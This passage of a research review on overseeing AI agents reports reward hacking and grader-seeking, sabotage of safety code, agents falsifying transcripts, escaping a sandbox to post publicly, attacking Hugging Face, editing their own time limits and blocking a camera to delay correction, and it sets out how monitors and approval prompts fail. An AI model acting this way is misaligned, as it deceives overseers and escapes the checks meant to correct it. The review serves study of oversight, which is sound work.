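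Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The team then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader more at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

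Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these roles.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
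|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because exposure to so much text about honesty seems to have made the models more honest regardless of which party wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had taught more than how to edit tests, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

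The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model, and a first attempt to reproduce it in another model did not find the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up.

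### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training a model on more kinds of task may encourage reward-seeking, which earns reward on all of them. Such training is a natural response to a model that learns the wrong lesson, because it is meant to stop narrow tricks from working. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments.

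For example, suppose a rewarded habit becomes twice as common relative to other behaviour with every 50 rounds of practice, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. Each environment has its own narrow trick, which starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking.

| Environments | Doublings for each narrow trick | Doublings for reward-seeking | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Narrow trick, by 1,000 to 1 |
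| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | Reward-seeking, by about 33 to 1 |

Training reinforces each trick only in its own environment, but it reinforces reward-seeking in every environment. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the environments are varied enough, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in that starting probability.

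The table simplifies by letting rare habits spread as fast as common ones. They probably don't, because training can reward a habit only when the model displays it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for a standard training method in which a model produces a group of answers to each problem and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of answers, one batch changes its weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

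Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe and Ā is how far those answers score above average, in standard deviations. Suppose answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations above those without it. Then Ā is (1 − π)g for the behaviour and −πg for the alternatives, and the behaviour's log-odds rise by 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch.

That is about 25 times as fast at π = 0.5 as at π = 0.01. If g stays constant, a behaviour takes three and a half times as long to grow from 1 to 10 per cent of answers as from 10 to 90 per cent. Anyone checking small samples will therefore see very little for most of the run and then a rapid change. The Beam developers compared such predictions with 318 training runs and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later frequency better than starting frequency alone.

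A surprise of this kind is much easier to correct during training than in a market, since developers can go back to an earlier version of the model, but they have to recognise the change first, which is difficult. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as a model that shares its developers' aims, so developers cannot tell the two apart by their training scores. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the difference either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither its instructions nor its reasoning had mentioned.

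### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change behaviour that nobody was scoring. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model that had only learned to predict text several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. The model learned about these cheats either from invented documents or from its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where these cheats would work.

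The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. One task was to build a detector for reward hacking, and the model's detectors were on average 65 per cent as effective as those of a comparison model that had not learned to hack.

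MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the model standard safety training based on people's preferences between chat replies. It then behaved well in conversations that resembled this training but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A company that tested the model only in such conversations would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

Adding one sentence to the training instructions, with the reward unchanged, worked better. The sentence told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, probably because a model that cheats with permission does not learn to be the sort of system that breaks rules. This is an easy way to limit the spread of the damage, but it does not stop the cheating, and a trading agent that drained a market with permission would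 harm the savers just as much.

It is unclear how general the spread is. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b in varied coding environments where the models could cheat. Both models learned to cheat, also cheated in environments with a different structure, and sought reward more than before. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model became badly misaligned in the way Anthropic's model had. This may be partly because Anthropic's model had been told about the tricks in advance, but the base models and tasks also differed.

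Both studies found that models learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small games, each with a different loophole, that language models often learned to exploit without being told to.

### Rewarding one step at a time

If a reward teaches agents to cheat, designers can search automatically for a better one, but the search can only guard against problems that occur while it runs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used small agents that earned reward by satisfying simulated needs. In earlier work with a hand-designed reward, agents given an easy action that reset their needs kept using it and stopped doing their task. The new experiment searched over twelve settings of the reward for those that best served the designer's goal, then retrained an agent with the reset action available. The reward found by the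 search gave no protection against this shortcut.

Impact penalties and inverse reward design change what the agent optimises. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead limited how far ahead the reward can reach. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns now plus the reward that follows later, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and collect on it several steps afterwards. Under MONA, training proceeds as follows:

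1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how promising the step looks for the future, before seeing how it turns out.
3. The agent receives the immediate reward plus this approval.
4. Nothing that happens later changes the credit for the step.

Suppose a trading agent can place a small order that earns $1,000 now and $3,000 later. Alternatively, it can sell heavily to frighten other investors, losing $2,000 now and gaining $20,000 later by buying from them cheaply. The overseer understands the first plan and gives it approval worth $3,000, but she sees no reason for the second and gives it no approval.

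| First step | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Heavy selling | $18,000 | −$2,000 |

The agent won't learn the heavy selling if she doesn't approve of it, even if she doesn't recognise it as manipulation. If she mistakenly thought it clever and gave it more than $6,000 of approval, the agent would learn it.

The same figures show a drawback of the method. If the second plan were honest but too subtle for her to follow, an agent trained with MONA would still reject it, and the fund would give up $14,000. Such an agent can't learn long plans whose value its overseer doesn't foresee, and those may be the plans people most want a capable agent for.

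Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its score rose while its programs got worse. MONA instead rewarded the model's tests according to an overseer's opinion of them, and the programs improved although the score was lower. In the second setting, a model assessed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to pass on information in the first step that it was not supposed to use in the second.

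The third setting is closest to the problem of late correction. An agent in a grid world earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more. It had learned to delay its own correction because the extra time let it earn more reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and earned less reward.

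MONA would help less with the fund in the opening example. Its agent profits from each sale immediately, so shortening the horizon removes none of the incentive to sell. Only the overseer's disapproval could outweigh that incentive, and she would have to see that the market was running out of buyers. MONA's effect therefore depends heavily on the length of a step. With one-second steps, it blocks any plan that takes two seconds to earn a reward unless the overseer supports it, but an agent with day-long steps could drain a market and profit from it within one step.

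### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Another approach tries to shape how a model reasons about right and wrong, in the hope that this carries over to situations that were not scored in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models, using a test that put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the people, not the model, had to choose in those cases. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

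OpenAI has looked for a similar effect by rewarding good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, rewarding traits including truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They found broad improvements on alignment tests beyond the training situations.

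Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in his December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two Anthropic accounts partly agree. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly, but they showed that the effects of better-chosen training material can carry over further. Judging by Lindsey's remark, developers can't yet count on this.

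Reward-seeking also makes a near-zero score on fictional dilemmas harder to interpret, because a model that had learned what graders of such dilemmas like would score equally well. Højmark and colleagues argue that alignment training may mainly teach a strong reward-seeker what the grader rewards in each setting. Their method could be used to test the model from *Teaching Claude Why* for this, by training copies of it to believe that the grader prefers misconduct and seeing whether the good behaviour persists.

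### From short tests to agents left alone

Controlled comparisons have found that reward can teach a language model to cheat and can make its behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader wants. Nearly all of these comparisons involve short tasks. Højmark and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work and say they care most about long and complex projects.

Applying these results to an agent that works alone for weeks requires inference. Højmark and colleagues reason that a reward-seeker has nothing to follow without a grader, so nobody can predict its behaviour from how it acted under supervision. It might carry on as before out of habit, or it might act for an imagined grader. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a transcript check that did not exist. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests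 that an agent's aims could shift during long deployments, and that one copy might start pursuing an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared memory or messages. None of the experiments described here tests whether this happens.

Reward-seeking also complicates the case for faster correction. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking agent may behave well if it believes a monitor will catch a harmful act within seconds, but may treat the hours before an end-of-day check as unsupervised. A shorter delay would then prevent some harm from starting as well as limit its growth, but only while the agent believed the monitor would catch it.

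An experiment could directly measure how delayed correction affects what agents learn to pursue. Researchers would build a long task with a flawed reward that omits some harm, a separate measure of that harm, and an overseer who reliably stops harmful behaviour D steps after it begins. They would train copies of one model with D set to 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, half of them on the flawed reward and half on a repaired version. Then they would test every copy at all four delays.

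Testing each copy at delays other than the one it was trained with is essential, because a longer delay allows more damage even when the agent behaves identically. Any difference in behaviour between copies tested at the same delay comes from what they learned. If they behave the same, delay matters only because it gives harm more time to grow. Some test runs should also give the agent false information about the delay, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader, to distinguish a calculated response from a habit. Distinguishing a 10 per cent rate of serious harm from a 20 per cent rate, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, takes about 200 runs per condition. The four training delays, two rewards and four test delays make 32 conditions, or 6,400 runs, before the tests with false information. That many runs would be practical with short simulated tasks but not with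 week-long ones.

No published experiment on language-model agents appears to have varied the delay before human correction and compared rewards. Højmark and colleagues varied beliefs about the grader, and Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the reward reached. Itkin's simulation varied the delay, but it used simple Q-learners and did not compare rewards. No one has therefore measured how much a better objective reduces the need for quick correction in a trained agent.

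## Evidence on real-time monitoring and human intervention

An experiment can assume an overseer who always stops harm after a fixed delay. In a company, stopping an agent takes five steps:

1. Software records what the agent does, such as a command it runs or an order it sends.
2. An automatic check examines the record for signs of harm.
3. If the signs are strong enough, the system raises an alarm.
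4. A person looks at the alarm and decides whether it is real and what to do.
5. A person or a program stops the agent.

Each step takes time, and a failure at any of them lets the harm continue. Knight Capital's staff received automatic emails about the fault but did not treat them as alarms. Summer Yue decided at once to stop her agent but had to run to her computer to do it. At OpenAI, the failure in June 2026 was in the human decision: responders traced a security alert to the right evaluation but let it run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

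The record is reliable only if the agent can't change it. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators of that attack found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Before the action or after it

Checking every action before it takes effect stops blocked actions from doing harm, but it delays all the others. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session. An automatic check lasting half a second adds about four minutes to the session. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action adds more than four hours, plus any time she is away from her desk.

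Reviewing an agent's actions after a session doesn't slow the agent down, but correction then has to wait for the session to end, a reviewer to become available and the review to be completed. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so only a check beforehand could have stopped it.

Companies check coding agents' actions both after and before they run. In March 2026, OpenAI used a language model to review its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning after their sessions had ended and send suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that examines each of the coding agent's actions before it runs. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. If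 it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions herself.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that only the whole sequence reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

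OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Because the session is paused before the user decides, a slow reply delays the work without giving the harm more time to grow.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems too lenient in at least one case, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

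### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Even a monitor this accurate would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and only 9 or 10 true ones. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 34 hours of staff time a day.

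The table compares this monitor with three others, also invented.

| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 34 hours |
| More sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 334 hours |
| Less sensitive: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 3.6 hours |
| First monitor followed by a second check | 9.0 | 50 | 2 hours |

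Correction is delayed further when a monitor raises more alarms than people can review. The first monitor raises about 42 alarms an hour, and one person can review 30. If one reviewer is always on duty, an alarm raised at the end of the first day waits nearly ten hours for review, and one raised at the end of the first week waits almost three days.

In the last row, the second check passes on 95 per cent of true alarms and 5 per cent of false ones. This saves 32 hours of review a day but misses one extra harmful action every two days. That trade-off is worthwhile if the two checks make different mistakes, but if both flag the same harmless actions, most of the false alarms will still reach people.

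A better objective reduces harm but not false alarms. If retraining halves the harmful actions to five a day, the monitor still raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 210 is then real, so reviewers have even less reason to expect the next one to matter.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automatic layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works, rather than the text it writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it efficiently and in real time. Layers make sense given the arithmetic above,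 because a first check that uses little compute can cover everything and slower checks can work through what it flags.

In July 2026 OpenAI had no real-time monitoring on the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). From 7 August OpenAI monitored all use of its Astra model with tools, and it also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The probes sample every token, are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and add roughly 20 per cent to the computing required.

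By October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps that outside testers found in the system as it stood on 21 July.

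An alert within 30 minutes would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, which developed over several days, but it would be much too slow in a market. Harm that doubles every ten minutes grows eightfold in half an hour. Wang and Saxena's simulated traders placed their orders within about four minutes of the false headline, and only automatic controls can act in time at that speed.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Henry considers this a good argument for monitoring, since nobody had switched it on and the attack is therefore not evidence that it fails. He adds that written reasoning is the agent's description of itself, which is different from what the model computes.

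OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it covers only the steps up to the alarm. Staff responded quickly enough in July that a day's warning would have been ample, but in June they had two weeks and did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI now plans to centralise and strengthen its incident response, the step that failed.

### What people do with an approval prompt

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how hard it is to supervise capable machines. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is less prepared to step in when it matters most.

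In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents. A user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them, and after enough approval prompts she stops paying close attention to what she approves. They call this approval fatigue. They also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan.

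Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests probably concern safe commands. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6 per cent of cases, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate did not change.

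Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers rejected just six commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that they approved. If the reviewers in the alarm example were as inattentive as these testers, they would recognise only one or two of the day's ten harmful actions, after 34 hours of work.

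Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own database. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands, and the alarm calculation depends most on that rate. Still, these limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 14 and 89 per cent.

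Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable picture of human supervision. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving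 each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is probably part of the explanation, but most interruptions are not made to stop a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, so its results can't be compared directly with the 13.6 per cent.

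Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, so people were less involved where an agent's mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions from limited context, without access to any checks that the companies carried out elsewhere.

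### Careless approval as a reward

Inattentive supervision can also make the agent's objective worse. In a scenario Mitchell and colleagues describe, a tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer counts her approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so the next user finds less to question and approves even faster. User approval, which was meant as corrective feedback, becomes a proxy reward that an agent can earn by being hard to check.

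Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but have not tested it. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the update was sycophantic, which shows that the last part of the loop can happen. Those users were rating replies, however, not supervising an agent's work. The loop also means that faster human responses don't help if people respond faster by reading less. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of careful oversight before training on them.

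One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. A counterargument is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The tester study supports this counterargument over a single session, in which attention fell with practice. But interruptions rose over hundreds of sessions, which suggests that some users do learn when to step in, so the objection may be partly right.

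### Limits beforehand and samples afterwards

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users need to monitor agents in real time, as well as decide beforehand what agents may do ("steering") and review the results afterwards ("post-hoc auditing"). They also conclude that each of these three methods has its own weaknesses.

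One strong argument for setting limits beforehand is that people evidently think harder about a plan than about each command in a long series. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of single actions, though some of those rejections must be matters of taste.

Users tend to loosen the limits over time, however. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules in effect allow any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode now ignores any rule broad enough to allow everything, but users can still leave auto mode.

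The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's program for automating research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Companies could also require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. In a company whose agents take a million actions a day, that would mean 8,000 requests a day, or 267 hours of review at two minutes each. The company would have to make the rule much narrower or make more actions reversible, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay on deletions.

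Reviewing a random sample works badly for rare harm. If ten of a million daily actions are harmful and people review 1,000 at random, they will find one about every 100 days, after roughly 1,000 harmful actions. If they spent the same hours on the monitor's alarms, they would see 9 or 10 harmful actions every day. Random samples are much better for finding common faults. If a fault affects 1 per cent of actions, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Sampling could therefore catch something like sycophancy, which is mild in any one conversation but whose harm adds up across millions, provided that reviewers recognise it.

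Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find, much as Anthropic did with its testers. An employer then learns within days whether human review works, without waiting for a real incident, and can give a reviewer who misses the errors a break or different work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on them.

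Monitoring doesn't help if the person who sees the problem can't act on it. Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, which was also Wiener's point about the patient with ataxia. Passi and Singh want the organisations that deploy agents to give supervisors time, training and authority along with the responsibility. Authority is probably the easiest of these to provide. The fund in the opening example could have decided who was allowed to stop its agent before the market opened.

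## Evidence on automatic trading halts, limits and rules

Deciding in advance who may stop an agent saves a few minutes, but having preset conditions stop it automatically saves more, because nobody has to notice the problem or agree on what to do. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic halts. Regulators introduced them after the US crash of October 1987, and exchanges around the world copied them.

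### How the main devices work

| Device | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | One share's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
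| Order checks under SEC Rule 15c3-5 | An order breaks a limit on price, size or credit, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Kill function under the EU's RTS 6 | Someone at the trading firm decides to use it | The firm's unexecuted orders are cancelled at once |

The first two devices measure price falls from different starting points. Limit Up-Limit Down compares a share's price with its average over the previous five minutes, and for most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute trades only about 2.5 per cent below that average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in 25 minutes without a pause. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous close and so catches slow falls too, but only if they affect the whole index. (After 3:25 p.m. only the 20 per cent level applies.)

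Both rules took their present form after the flash crash of May 2010. The market-wide breaker did not trigger during the crash because it required a fall of about 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent at worst. The futures exchange's own software caused the pause that day.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check every order before sending it, using controls that its customers cannot switch off. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital. But even a working check covers only one broker's orders. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares at $100, each order is worth $30,000 and would probably pass, although together the sales could crash a thin market.

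Since January 2018, an set of EU rules called RTS 6 has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to tell which algorithm placed each order, and to have monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem. Five seconds is fast for a person, but Knight's program averaged about 7,500 trades in that time. The kill function also leaves completed trades in place. If the fund in the opening example had used one at 10:03, its agent's pending orders would have been cancelled, but the fund would still have been short of the shares and the savers' standing orders would still have been selling.

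Wang and Saxena point out that algorithmic traders must already have controls of the kind missing from the language-model designs they reviewed.

### Four halts in March 2020

Before March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading only once, in October 1997. As the coronavirus spread that month, it stopped trading four times in eight trading days, always at the first level.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | S&P 500 at the close |
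|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so the further falls do not show that the halts failed. A halt gives people time to find buyers and check their information, but it does not remove the reasons for selling. The index never reached the 13 per cent level. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rules.

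Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, was less sure. In an MIT Sloan account of his research, he asked whether the market had needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock.

### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened sharply lower. The S&P 500 was down about 5 per cent at its lowest, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But the Limit Up-Limit Down rules paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, including repeated pauses in some funds.

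Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or been paused, so those traders could not work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase. They cut back their trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The bands also limited how fast prices could rise, so some funds triggered another pause as their prices recovered.

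Each pause followed the rule, but the rule applied to each security separately, even though the securities' prices depended on one another. The five-second pause of 2010, by contrast, had covered a whole market. Exchanges later changed the procedure so that a paused security reopens first on the exchange that lists it.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day.

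On 4 January, the year's first trading day, the index had fallen 5 per cent by soon after lunch, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, its total fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the index hit the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The market was open for less than 15 minutes in total that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

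The thresholds were probably too close together. An investor who returned after the first halt knew that if the market fell another two percentage points, she would be unable to sell until the next day, so she had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the second threshold is six percentage points below the first, and reaching it halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

### The magnet effect

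Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Borrowing is one reason for this, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor uses $100,000 of her own money to control $1 million of index futures. While the market is open, she can sell as prices fall. If trading stops and restarts 10 per cent lower, she has lost all $100,000. The closer the index gets to the level that triggers a halt, the more urgently she needs to reduce her position, even if she thinks prices are already too low.

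Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which trading halts when prices fall to a set threshold. In the model, more optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. Because they could not sell during a halt, they have to sell shares and repay their loans before it begins. Pessimists buy those shares, but only at a lower price. As the market nears the threshold, prices swing more, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading increases sharply.

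Larger swings could make a halt much more likely. If an index moves at random, its chance of falling by d points within an hour is about 2Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of its hourly change and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold is 2 points away and σ is 1 point, the chance is about 5 per cent. If fear of the halt doubles σ, the chance rises to 32 per cent. In an earlier version of the model (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a breaker also makes the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

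Whether a circuit breaker harms investors overall depends on why they trade, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). A halt blocks useful trades if investors mostly trade to pass risk to people better able to bear it, but it can protect them from their own mistakes if they mostly speculate on false beliefs.

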